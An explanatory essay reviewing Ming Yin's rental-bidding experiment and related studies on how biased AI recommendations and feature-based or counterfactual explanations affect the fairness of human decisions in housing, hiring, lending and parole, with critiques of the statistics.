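# Ming Yin on how biased AI advice and explanations affect the fairness of human decisions

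## The question and how fairness is measured

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI model's recommendation or prediction. Judges in many American courts read a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Banks use models to manage credit risk, and employers use them in hiring. In each case, the model advises and a person decides. But models learn from records of past decisions, and if those records reflect discrimination, the models can reproduce it. AI bias here means a systematic difference in a model's output between social groups.

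When an AI adviser is biased against a group, the person making the decision may correct the bias or pass it on. This matters because lawmakers have begun to rely on human oversight, in which a person reviews an AI system's output and can reject it. Wang, Liang and Yin tested this with an online bidding task in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023). Participants bid on New York rental listings with help from a model whose level of bias against Black hosts varied, and some of them also saw explanations of its predictions. Stronger bias made bids less fair to Black hosts, and so, unexpectedly, did the explanations.

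Ming Yin, the study's third author, is an associate professor of computer science at Purdue University who runs large online experiments on how people behave around AI systems. In Purdue University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), which announced a $1 million research project that she co-leads, she said that researchers had mostly tried to make AI fair "in a one-shot setting" and had neglected "the feedback loop from humans as AI makes decisions repeatedly over time." Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, studied one side of that loop, the people who face a model's decisions repeatedly and can walk away or invest in their own qualifications. The bidding study covers the person who receives the advice, and only within a single sitting.

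### Copying or discounting

The simplest expectation is that a more biased model produces more biased decisions, because people who rely on its estimates adopt its errors. Alternatively, people might notice when a model is heavily biased, stop trusting it and discount its advice, in which case an obvious bias might do less harm than a subtle one. Wang and colleagues set out both possibilities without predicting which would hold. Partial correction is also possible. In work they cite by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people's AI-assisted decisions showed smaller racial and socioeconomic gaps than the model itself, though some of the bias remained.

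People can discount biased advice only if they detect the bias, and there is some reason to doubt that they detect much. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online participants predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Some participants saw a risk score and later rated how fair it was. Their ratings were not significantly related to the actual gap between Black and White defendants in the score's false positive rate (the rate at which it flagged people who were not rearrested and did not miss court). Many defenders of risk scores assume that judges can tell when to rely on them, which Green and Chen call unrealistic. But each participant saw only 25 defendants, a small sample for spotting a pattern. A bias in rental prices may be easier to see, particularly when two nearly identical listings appear consecutively.

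### What explanations might do

Researchers have developed many ways to explain a model's output. Two of them come up repeatedly in this field.

A feature-based explanation shows how much each input pushed the model's prediction up or down. Suppose an average listing costs $130 a night and a model predicts $125 for a particular flat. The explanation would show that the second bedroom added $20, weak reviews took off $10, and the host being Black took off $15. Wang and colleagues computed these contributions with SHAP, a widely used method, and showed them as colours. Red meant a feature raised the predicted price, blue meant it lowered the price, and a darker shade meant a larger effect.

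A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to recommend otherwise. For the same flat, it could read, "With a White host, the predicted price would have been $140." In an early and influential paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) considered how such explanations could help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

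Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) make the hopeful case in *Explaining Models* that explanations expose bias. They describe explanations as an interface through which people can find and fix fairness problems, and they tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers, using a model that predicted reoffending. One style included an explicit statement when race had decided a case: "Changing this person's race changes the prediction". Dodge and colleagues concluded that different styles may be better at exposing different fairness problems, so the choice of style matters even if explanations do expose bias.

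The opposite prediction is that explanations make people trust a model more than they should. *Explaining Models* hints at this worry, since it expects people who trust an explanation to trust the model behind it too. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a case study in which people with and without a background in AI looked at several kinds of explanation, one of which was just numbers with no context. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those who knew AI associated numbers with logical reasoning, even when they could not fully make sense of them, while the others took the numbers' obscurity as a sign of intelligence. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to visual explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood a system and how much they trusted it. Those ratings don't measure whether the system deserved the extra trust,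 and Maria De-Arteaga, in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, warns that explanations can create a false sense of trust.

An explanation can also be true and still leave out the bias. For the flat above, "With a third bedroom, the predicted price would have been $145" might be a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't mention race. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), which reports preliminary results, raises the concern that counterfactual explanations may focus attention on things a person can change and leave out the rest. The study also found that feature-based explanations gave people the mistaken impression that they knew how to obtain another outcome.

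### Demographic parity and its cost in accuracy

To say that a model is more or less biased, one needs a standard. Wang and colleagues use demographic parity, under which a model's outputs are distributed alike across groups. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, give the exact form for predictions that are numbers, such as prices. Write f(X) for the prediction that a model makes from a listing's features X, and A for the protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex. The model satisfies demographic parity if, for every group a and every price z,

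P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z].

Under this definition, if the model predicts at least $150 for 40% of all listings, it must do so for 40% of Black hosts' listings and 40% of White hosts' listings. The shares must match at every other price too. Agarwal and colleagues add a slack setting, ε, that limits how far a group's share may differ from the overall share. With ε = 0.005, each group's share in this example may be anywhere from 39.5% to 40.5%. With ε = 1, the limit has no effect, because two shares cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. Wang and colleagues trained their less biased model with ε = 0.005 and their more biased model with ε = 1.

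Hiding the host's race from a model does not guarantee parity, because another input, such as the neighbourhood, may be correlated with race and act as a proxy for it.

Parity has a price wherever the thing to be predicted differs between groups, and New York rents do differ. In the listings that Wang and colleagues collected, Black hosts charged $136.50 a night on average and White hosts $196.80. Some of that gap reflects size, location and the like. After matching on such characteristics the averages were $134.60 and $161.80, a gap of about $27. (The matching was coarse, with each numerical characteristic split into just two bands, so other differences between the listings may account for part of the $27.)

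Now take a model that obeys demographic parity on the matched listings. It must predict the same average price for both groups, say $150. That is $15.40 too high on average for Black hosts and $11.80 too low for White hosts, and the two errors add up to $27.20, exactly the gap. Moving the common average up or down shifts error from one group to the other, but the sum cannot fall below the gap. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves the general result:

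average error for group 0 + average error for group 1 ≥ |average price for group 0 − average price for group 1|,

where errors count as positive whether the prediction is too high or too low. If the two groups' average prices are equal, the right-hand side is zero and this source of conflict disappears. Zhao states the theorem for models that do not receive the protected attribute as an input. The argument from averages needs only that both groups get the same average prediction, so it holds equally for a model that does see race.

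When Wang and colleagues find bids "unfair", they mean the bids are unequal, even if they match market prices. They cite earlier research in which demographic parity came closest to ordinary people's idea of fairness. That is a reason to use it, but one can still object that a bidder who offers less for a Black host's flat because such flats really are cheaper has made a good forecast and should not be called unfair. Some other standards would allow such bids. Under bounded group loss, for example, which Agarwal and colleagues also study, a model is fair if its error stays below a set level for each group, so one that reproduced the New York price gap perfectly would pass. The disagreement is about whether the gap itself should be corrected.

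### From the model's bias to the person's bids

Parity describes the model. For the people, Wang and colleagues measure demographic disparity, which is a person's average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to White hosts, each bid taken as a share of the client's budget:

demographic disparity = mean(bid ÷ budget, Black hosts) − mean(bid ÷ budget, White hosts).

Dividing each bid by the budget puts bids on cheap and expensive listings on the same scale. Suppose someone bids $110 against a $200 budget and $150 against a $250 budget on two Black hosts' listings. The shares are 0.55 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.575. With the same budgets, the person bids $120 and $160 on two White hosts' listings, so the shares are 0.60 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.62. The disparity is 0.575 − 0.62 = −0.045, which means the bids to Black hosts were lower by an average of 4.5% of the budget, or $9 on a $200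 budget. A disparity of zero means equal treatment on average. This test is looser than demographic parity, which compares whole distributions, and it also picks up any difference between the listings themselves unless the researchers match them.

Demographic disparity shows that bids are unequal without showing how they came to be so. A second measure, AI influence, records how far a person's bid moves from the unaided average towards the AI's prediction:

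AI influence = (bid − unaided average) ÷ (AI's prediction − unaided average).

The unaided average comes from participants who bid on the same listing without any AI. If they bid $120 on average, the AI predicts $100 and a person who has seen the prediction bids $110, then influence is (110 − 120) ÷ (100 − 120) = 0.5, because the bid is halfway between the unaided average and the prediction. A bid of $120 gives 0 and a bid of $100 gives 1. Influence can also fall outside that range. A bid of $95 is below the prediction and gives 1.25, while a bid of $125 moves away from the prediction and gives −0.25.

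The measure has two weaknesses. First, a person who would have bid $110 anyway also scores 0.5, so one person's score is little evidence that the prediction influenced them, though random assignment to groups makes the averages meaningful. Second, the score can become very large when the prediction is very close to the unaided average. With a prediction of $119 in the example above, the same $110 bid would score 10. Green and Chen, who used the formula before Wang and colleagues adapted it, dropped cases where the two numbers were nearly equal, but Wang and colleagues' definition includes no such cut-off.

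### Disparate interaction

The influence of AI advice can depend on the group of the person being judged. If influence is 0.5 for a Black host's listing and 0.3 for a White host's, and the AI's prediction is $20 below the unaided average for both, the advice lowers the bid by $10 for the Black host and $6 for the White host. This difference in influence is called a disparate interaction.

Rearranging the influence formula shows how this adds to the model's own bias:

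bid = unaided average + influence × (AI's prediction − unaided average).

If two similar listings would each get an average bid of $120 without AI advice, a biased AI might predict $100 for the Black host's listing and $110 for the White host's. With an influence of 0.5 on both, the bids are $110 and $115, so they differ by $5, half of the AI's $10 gap. If the influence is 0.5 for the Black host's listing but 0.3 for the White host's, the bids are $110 and $117, and the uneven response to the advice adds $2 to the difference.

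The idea comes from Green and Chen's pretrial experiment. Their risk score did not use race as an input, but participants could see each defendant's race, and they were readier to follow the score upwards for Black defendants. When the score was higher than the average unaided prediction, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. When it was lower, its influence was practically the same for both (0.61 and 0.60). The gap was partly a response to race itself and partly a response to prior convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The score already took these convictions into account, so participants in effect counted them twice. The evidence for the gap is moderate, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in influence ran from 0.02 to 0.25 and the participants were lay people, not judges, who spent about 20 minutes on the task.

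Green and Chen found further support in a larger follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They assigned 1,156 people in the pretrial setting to work unaided or to see the score in one of five ways. With a plain display, upward influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants. It was higher for Black defendants under all five displays, and the gap was statistically significant in three. The gap was not significant when people saw feature-based explanations, but they still departed from the score towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. The gap was smallest, at 0.07, when people had to record their own prediction before they saw the score.

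Wang and colleagues adopted the practice of splitting cases by the direction of the advice. The split matters for interpreting their results because advice does harm in a courtroom when it raises the estimate of risk, but harms a host who wants a good price when it lowers the estimate of price.

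## The rental bidding experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant played a travel agent booking one-night stays in New York City for clients. For every listing, the participant saw the client's budget and a profile with 21 features, such as the host's race, the number of beds and the review scores, and then entered a bid. The budget was $200 for a listing with one bed and $250 for anything larger.

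Each host had a hidden asking price, the lowest amount they would accept. Participants earned half of the remaining budget if their bid met or exceeded that price, and nothing otherwise. If the budget was $200 and the asking price was $130, a bid of $140 earned $30, a bid of $180 earned $10 and a bid of $129 earned nothing. The best approach was therefore to guess the asking price and bid slightly above it. The researchers converted these earnings into real bonuses at a rate of 200 to 1, so $30 in the game was worth 15 cents, on top of a $2 base payment.

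### The listings and the two models

The experiment used real Airbnb listings from a public dataset from December 2021, with the price each host charged as the asking price. To establish the hosts' race, the researchers ran facial recognition software on profile photos and had annotators check the results. This left 3,884 listings whose hosts they could verify as Black or White. Participants saw a photo from a research database of someone of the same race and gender as the host, instead of the host's own photo.

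A model trained to predict prices will tend to learn the $27 gap between Black and White hosts' matched listings unless something prevents it. The researchers trained two linear regression models on half of the listings. They constrained the less biased one to stay close to demographic parity. The more biased one had no effective fairness limit, which made it an ordinary regression, and a company that fitted a simple pricing model to these data without considering fairness could end up with something similar.

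The researchers checked the red and blue shading in the explanations for all ten listings that participants would see with the AI's help. In the more biased model, the host being Black lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount, while race made very little difference in the less biased model. The bias was therefore visible in the explanations, although race was only one of 21 features on the screen.

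### Five groups and twenty listings

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. The control group had no AI. The other four had either the less biased or the more biased model, with or without explanations. Everyone first went through a tutorial showing the distribution of one-night prices in New York and had to answer questions about the task correctly before continuing.

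Participants then bid on ten listings. Those in the AI groups used a predictive tool, which the researchers described as a free trial. The researchers then told these groups that the trial was over, and everyone bid on ten more listings unaided. Participants did not learn whether any bids had succeeded until the end.

The first ten listings were the same for everyone. Eight covered every combination of the host's race, the number of beds (one or several), and whether the host was a "superhost" (a status Airbnb gives to well-rated hosts). The other two were a nearly identical pair, one with a Black host and one with a White host. After a participant bid on the first of the pair, the researchers told them it was no longer available but that there was a very similar listing nearby, owned by a host of a different race. The second listing then appeared, with the participant's earlier bid and the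 AI's earlier prediction still on the screen.

The paired listings come close to isolating the effect of race, but they also draw attention to it. People who have just heard that the main difference between two flats is the host's race may take care to bid the same on both. The paired listings could therefore understate how unequally people bid when race is just one detail among many. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

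### Bids with the AI's help

Wang and colleagues report the median demographic disparity, the disparity of the middle participant when participants are ranked by disparity. A negative figure means lower bids to Black hosts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor tested had no effect.

| Listings | Comparison | Median disparity | On a $200 budget | p |
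|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Less biased model / more biased model | −0.008 / −0.032 | −$1.60 / −$6.40 | < 0.001 |
| Matched pair | Without / with explanations | 0 / −0.036 | $0 / −$7.20 | 0.032 |
| All ten | Less biased model / more biased model | −0.004 / −0.082 | −$0.80 / −$16.40 | < 0.001 |
| All ten | Without / with explanations | −0.011 / −0.023 | −$2.20 / −$4.60 | 0.025 |

On all ten listings, both groups with the more biased model bid less fairly than both groups with the less biased model and the control group (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Most of the $16.40 gap must come from the model, because the groups with the less biased model bid on the same flats and had a median gap of only 80 cents. Differences between the flats could explain part of it, since eight of the ten listings were not matched. People did not discount the more biased model's advice enough to cancel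 its bias.

The evidence from the matched pair is weaker. Participants who had the more biased model without explanations bid less fairly than the control group (p = 0.006), but Wang and colleagues report that these participants did not differ significantly from either group with the less biased model. Participants who had the more biased model with explanations did differ significantly from both of the less biased model groups.

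Participants' bids were still less biased than their model's predictions. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people can partly correct a model's bias. They may be right, but the same result would appear if nobody had noticed the bias. A person who moves halfway towards every prediction, whatever the host's race, passes on only half of the model's racial gap.

### How solid is the explanation effect?

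The finding that explanations made bids less fair is the study's most surprising result, but also its less secure one. It is a main effect, comparing everyone who saw explanations with everyone who did not, across both the more biased and the less biased model. Wang and colleagues report no significant difference between people who saw explanations and people who did not when both groups used the same model. The result therefore supports the claim that explanations made bids less fair on average, but does not establish that they did so for users of either model in particular.

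Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations may have led participants to "justify" the model's bias as a hidden pattern in the data rather than alerting them to it. If so, the harm should occur mostly among users of the more biased model, since the less biased model had almost no racial pattern to justify. The paper does not report a test of whether the effect of explanations depended on the model, which would provide direct evidence on this interpretation.

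The p-values for explanations, 0.032 and 0.025, are also modest, and they are not independent confirmations because the ten listings include the matched pair. The table contains four tests, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Both results for the model's bias meet that threshold, but neither result for explanations does.

The statistical method is also a problem. None of the study's measures followed a normal distribution, so the researchers used the aligned rank transform. To test one factor, this technique subtracts the estimated effects of everything else from each value, ranks what remains and analyses the ranks. Tsandilas and Casiez tested it on simulated data in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* and found that the subtraction can go wrong when the data are skewed or some groups are more spread out than others. A strong effect of one factor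 can then produce a false effect of another. In one of their examples, the technique gave p = 0.00062 for a factor that had no real effect, while a method suited to the data gave p = 0.18.

In the bidding study, the model's bias has a strong effect and the explanations have a weak one, so the result for explanations is the one at risk. The size of the problem depends on the shape of the data, and the explanation effect may well be real. But Tsandilas and Casiez recommend abandoning the technique altogether, and reanalyzing the bids with another method would be more useful than arguing about the p-values.

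### Why explanations might have made bids less fair

Even if the effect is real, the "justifying" account is still a conjecture, because the paper reports no measure of whether participants noticed the bias, how fair they thought the model was or how much they trusted it. A simpler possibility is that explanations made the advice more persuasive in general, so people adopted more of the model's predictions and, with them, more of its bias.

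Participants may also have treated the shading as useful information about prices. The experiment paid them to predict what hosts would accept, and Black hosts did charge less on average. For example, suppose a Black host charges $134.60 and a White host charges $161.80, the matched average prices, and the budget for each listing is $200. Someone who bids $165 on both earns $17.50 twice, or $35. Someone who bids $140 to the Black host and $165 to the White host earns $30 and $17.50, or $47.50, which is 36% more.

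The paper does not report how accurate the bids were or how much each group earned, so it is unclear whether participants who followed the more biased model made or lost money, though the Black hosts would have received less either way. If the participants made money, a warning about the model's bias might not have changed their behaviour much, because they had a financial reason to follow it.

Wang and colleagues call for explanations that better expose a model's biases. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) later tested this idea on simulated parole decisions.

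### Did the advice sway people unevenly?

To find out how the bids became unequal, Wang and colleagues compared the AI's influence on bids to Black and White hosts. They subtracted the average influence for White hosts from the average for Black hosts, separately for predictions above and below the control group's average bid.

When the prediction was higher, the median difference was 0.166 with the less biased model and 0 with the more biased one (p = 0.035). The less biased model's upward advice had more effect on bids to Black hosts than on bids to White hosts, an advantage that disappeared with the more biased model. For a prediction $20 above the unaided average, a difference of 0.166 would add about $3.30 more to a Black host's bid than to a White host's.

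When the prediction was lower, the median difference was −0.004 with the less biased model and 0.092 with the more biased one (p < 0.001), so the more biased model's advice lowered bids to Black hosts more than bids to other hosts. If the prediction were $20 below the unaided average, a difference of 0.092 would lower the bid to a Black host by about $1.80 more. Explanations seemed to have a similar effect, with a median difference of 0.045 with them and 0 without them, but this result was not quite significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.061).

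Wang and colleagues conclude that biased models and explanations lead to unfair bids partly by causing disparate interactions. The pattern fits that account, but they do not mention a weakness in the comparison between the models. For the same listing, one model's prediction can be above the unaided average and the other's below it. If the control group bids an average of $120 on a Black host's flat, and the less biased model predicts $125 and the more biased model $105, the flat counts as upward advice for the first model and downward advice for the second. So the two models' figures can come from different listings, and with only ten listings to divide, one or two flats could make a large difference.

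Participants' bidding strategy can also make the model's measured influence differ between hosts even when they trust it equally. Participants had good reason to bid a little above the price they expected, since a bid that was even slightly too low earned nothing. For example, two flats might each have an unaided average of $120, with the more biased model predicting $80 for the Black host's flat and $100 for the White host's. A participant who fully believes both predictions and always adds $10 for safety would bid $90 and $110. The influence formula gives (90 − 120) ÷ (80 − 120) = 0.75 for the Black host and (110 − 120) ÷ (100 − 120) = 0.5 for the White host, because the fixed $10 lowers measured influence less when the prediction is further from the unaided average. A model that predicts especially low prices for Black hosts could therefore produce some of the reported pattern without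 any difference in trust.

The finding that the more biased model made bids less fair is based only on the bids, so neither problem affects it. But both problems make it harder to know how much of that unfairness came from people responding to the advice unevenly and how much came from people following biased advice evenly.

### Bids after the AI was gone

In the second set of ten listings, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in demographic disparity among the five groups, either in the matched pairs or across all ten listings. Bids from people who had just used the more biased model were not detectably less fair than bids from people who had never used an AI.

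They offer two possible reasons. Participants received no feedback on their bids, so they could not tell whether the patterns in the AI's predictions were worth learning. They had also seen only ten predictions, which may be too few to learn from.

In the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that people's later decisions "no longer exhibit significant unfairness across racial groups". This does not prove that the AI had no lasting effect, because a lack of significant differences can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. The 459 participants were in five groups, with an average of about 92 in each. The second set of listings also made a small effect harder to detect. Everyone bid on the same ten flats in the first set, but in the second, the researchers drew each person's listings at random from a pool of 40 ordinary listings and five matched pairs. Differences between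 flats would have added noise to the comparison. The paper does not give a range of plausible effect sizes, which would have shown how large a lasting effect the data could rule out. Later experiments in other settings have found that biased advice can have lasting effects.

### Who took part, and what that leaves open

Of 678 participants, 459 remained after the researchers removed anyone who failed one of three attention checks or bid less than $20 on any listing, the cutoff for the lowest 5% of bids. Such screening is sensible on Mechanical Turk, where some people click through tasks as fast as they can. But it removed almost a third of the sample after random assignment, and the paper does not report exclusions by group. If the explanations made the task more tiring and more people who saw them failed the checks, the remaining participants in those groups would not be quite comparable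 with those in the other groups.

Wang and colleagues warn against applying the results to very different settings. The stakes were low, at a few cents per bid, and they studied only one kind of decision. Few of the participants were Black, so the study provides little evidence about whether Black bidders respond differently to a model that is biased against Black hosts. They recommend recruiting balanced numbers of Black and White participants in future studies. They also note that a short online experiment may not reflect what happens when people use a biased system for months or years.

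Participants were relatively unbiased when they bid on their own, so a biased model could hardly do anything except make their bids less fair. This is the experiment's most important limitation for judging AI advice in general. If people start with a strong bias, even a somewhat biased model might make their decisions more equal, but the experiment could not show this.

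## Other experiments on biased advice and explanations

Other researchers have varied the direction of an AI's bias, the kind of explanation and the time people spend with the advice. They agree that people adopt much of an adviser's bias, but their results differ on whether explanations help and what happens once the advice stops.

### How closely people follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who passed over the fifth had to choose two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

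The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations. In the severe bias condition, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the moderate condition, its recommendations either matched or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. The table gives the estimated share of choices with a White majority.

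| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. Under severe bias they fell 9 to 15 points short of full agreement, so they resisted the blatant bias, but only slightly. The direction of the bias made little difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them. For high-status jobs, severe bias against White candidates made these participants 45 points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without advice.

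These rates are probably close to the upper limit. The researchers had matched the four qualified résumés for quality, so the recommendation was often the only reason to prefer one candidate to another, and participants could follow it without choosing a weaker candidate. The AI gave no reasons for its recommendations. A language model that argued for its choice might persuade more people, or it might give them something to object to, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

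People follow biased advice less when they have better evidence of their own. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, showed participants pairs of job candidates with a headshot and numerical scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man was paired with a woman, the scripted AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, regardless of the scores. Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates were comparable. Someone who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time, so the advice clearly affected participants' choices, but less than severely biased advice did in the résumé experiment.

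The effect was weaker still in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), where participants could see the right answer. They classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI was right about every kind of image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. "Bias" here means this systematic error and has nothing to do with social groups. In the second of three experiments, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for people without it.

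### What feature-based explanations change

The evidence that explanations made rental bids less fair was statistically weak, but Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found the same effect in another task. They asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, and showed them predictions from a model trained to be biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men shown and 40% of the women shown. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, the protected attribute. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and a women's college acted as a proxy for gender.

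Under both kinds of bias, participants who saw feature-based explanations accepted fewer women than participants who did not, and acceptance rates became less equal. Each result was statistically significant before and after correction for multiple tests.

Explanations helped people notice the bias when gender was shown. Participants who saw the explanations rated the model as less fair, but they still made less equal decisions. When the bias worked through the university, explanations did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was. One participant, who already knew that the model was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". This is only one remark, but it fits the kind of reasoning that Wang and colleagues suspected among their bidders.

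The explanations also made decisions more accurate, but anyone who followed the model's bias would tend to score well, because the researchers had added gender to real loan records so that women repaid late more often. Similarly, a bidder could earn more by offering Black hosts less.

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all of them about the model's bias. They explained the "80% rule" from American discrimination law, under which a disadvantaged group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The model's figure was about 65%. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

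Among people who had explanations and faced the proxy bias, acceptance rates became more equal after the disclosure. Where gender was visible, people with explanations accepted more women after the disclosure, but acceptance rates did not become significantly more equal. Disclosure without explanations had no significant effect on equality either. People who had both explanations and disclosure did not differ significantly from people who had neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

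Even that conclusion needs some caution. Nobody judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice could account for part of the change. People who have just heard that a model breaks a fairness rule can also guess what the researchers hope to see, which may affect their decisions.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found that explanations can shift decisions in either direction, depending on what they highlight. Participants read 14 short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two AI models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. One model relied on gendered words and the other on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the explanations highlighted the words each model used.

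When the explanations highlighted gendered words, participants overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, for instance by classifying more women as professors, and the gap between error rates for men and women shrank. When the explanations highlighted job-related words, participants went along with the stereotypes and the gap grew. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups and a group that saw no explanations. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted were more willing to reject the AI's advice, but no better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

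Explanations that revealed the use of gender led to fairer decisions about biographies and less fair decisions about loans. One likely reason is that the loan explanations showed more besides gender, and people who see several good reasons may accept a bad one along with them. The biography explanations highlighted only gendered words, which were obviously irrelevant to the job. In the loan task, gender was one of six inputs, alongside sensible ones such as occupation and loan size. In the rental task, race was one of 21 inputs. Neither the biography experiment nor the loan experiment tested this reason directly. They also measured fairness differently, Schoeffer and colleagues by error rates and Goyal and colleagues by acceptance rates.

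In work published in 2024, Zhuoyan Li and Yin showed that someone who alters an AI's explanations can steer people's decisions without those people noticing.

### Charts of a model's bias

Daish and colleagues tested explanations that display a model's bias directly. Their 48 participants, half of them Black and half White, decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers had rearranged the records so that race and sex did not predict reoffending. Every participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how strongly the model supposedly discriminated by race and which inputs contributed to the bias.

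Fairness appeared to improve at each step. The researchers measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for White candidates. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts.

But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and a gap measured in this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Consider a judge who treats both groups alike and has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, which is roughly how accurate participants were in all three conditions. With four candidates from each group, this judge might easily be right about three Black candidates and two White ones, a gap of 25 points. With 16 from each group, luck evens out more, and so large a gap is less common. If X and Y are the numbers of correct decisions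 among n Black and n White candidates, the average gap is

expected gap = E|X − Y| ÷ n,

where E denotes the average over many repetitions and X and Y each follow a binomial distribution with n trials and a 0.6 chance of success.

| Condition | Candidates per group (n) | Chance gap | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| AI recommendation | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
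| Recommendation and chart | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would produce nearly the whole pattern. It would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank just as much, although the charts dealt only with race. The demographic parity results are also close to what chance would produce. Deciding parole by coin toss would give average gaps in denial rates of 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points, and the reported gaps by race were 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4.

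The accuracy gaps in the two AI conditions are slightly smaller than the chance figures, so a small real effect is possible. But real judges find some cases easier than others, and if both groups contain a similar mix of easy and hard cases, chance gaps will be somewhat smaller than those in the table.

Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection. They report that a simulation they ran with synthetic data before the experiment showed no significant effect from the differing numbers of decisions. They give no figures from it, and the result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, because a fall from 26.7 to 13.7 points among 48 even-handed judges would usually be statistically significant. Reanalysing eight randomly chosen decisions from each condition would be a fairer test.

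One result does not depend on gaps between groups. Of the candidates participants denied parole, 45% had reoffended in the condition without AI and 63% in the condition with charts. The 45% figure is odd. Half of all the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time should usually be right about more than half of their denials.

Even if the improvement were real, it would not show that people can correct a biased model. The recommendations were deliberately balanced across groups and were right only half the time, and the bias in the charts came from a random number generator. The researchers write that it is unclear why the charts made participants fairer.

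Daish and colleagues adapted their measures from *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a 2023 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang, Yin and others. It compared how groups and individuals judged reoffending risk with an AI's help. Groups made fairer decisions than individuals by the standard of equal accuracy across races. The study recorded which race each difference favoured, so chance differences in opposite directions would tend to cancel out. Daish and colleagues ignored the direction because real biases in opposite directions would cancel out too.

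### After the advice stops

The biased model in the rental experiment had no detectable effect on bidders once it was gone, but Vicente and Matute found a clear lasting effect in theirs. In their second experiment, 199 people classified 60 tissue images either with or without the AI, and then 25 more without it. On the type of image the AI had always got wrong, people who had used it made errors 18% of the time, against 5% for people who had not. They were also more likely to give the answer the AI was biased towards for new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells (58% against 43%). This suggests they had learned a rule from the AI and were not just slow to start paying attention again.

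The effect was larger in the third experiment, where the error rate was 37% with the AI and still 33% after it was removed. Another group first worked alone, with an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% when they got the AI. Having done the task well before did not protect them, and neither did noticing the AI's mistakes, which 81% of participants said they had done.

Kuhl and Bush tested whether an AI's gender bias still affected people's choices after they stopped using it. Participants judged 20 pairs of candidates alone, then 20 with the AI, then 20 alone again. Without explanations, their later choices shifted towards the gender that the AI had favoured. With counterfactual explanations, they shifted the other way (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern).

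The reversal is surprising because the explanations never mentioned gender. A typical one read, "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B". This was false, since the AI's choice between a man and a woman depended only on gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people resist the AI's preferences, perhaps without knowing why. Only 8 of 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias when given an optional, open-ended question, but others may have noticed it and said nothing.

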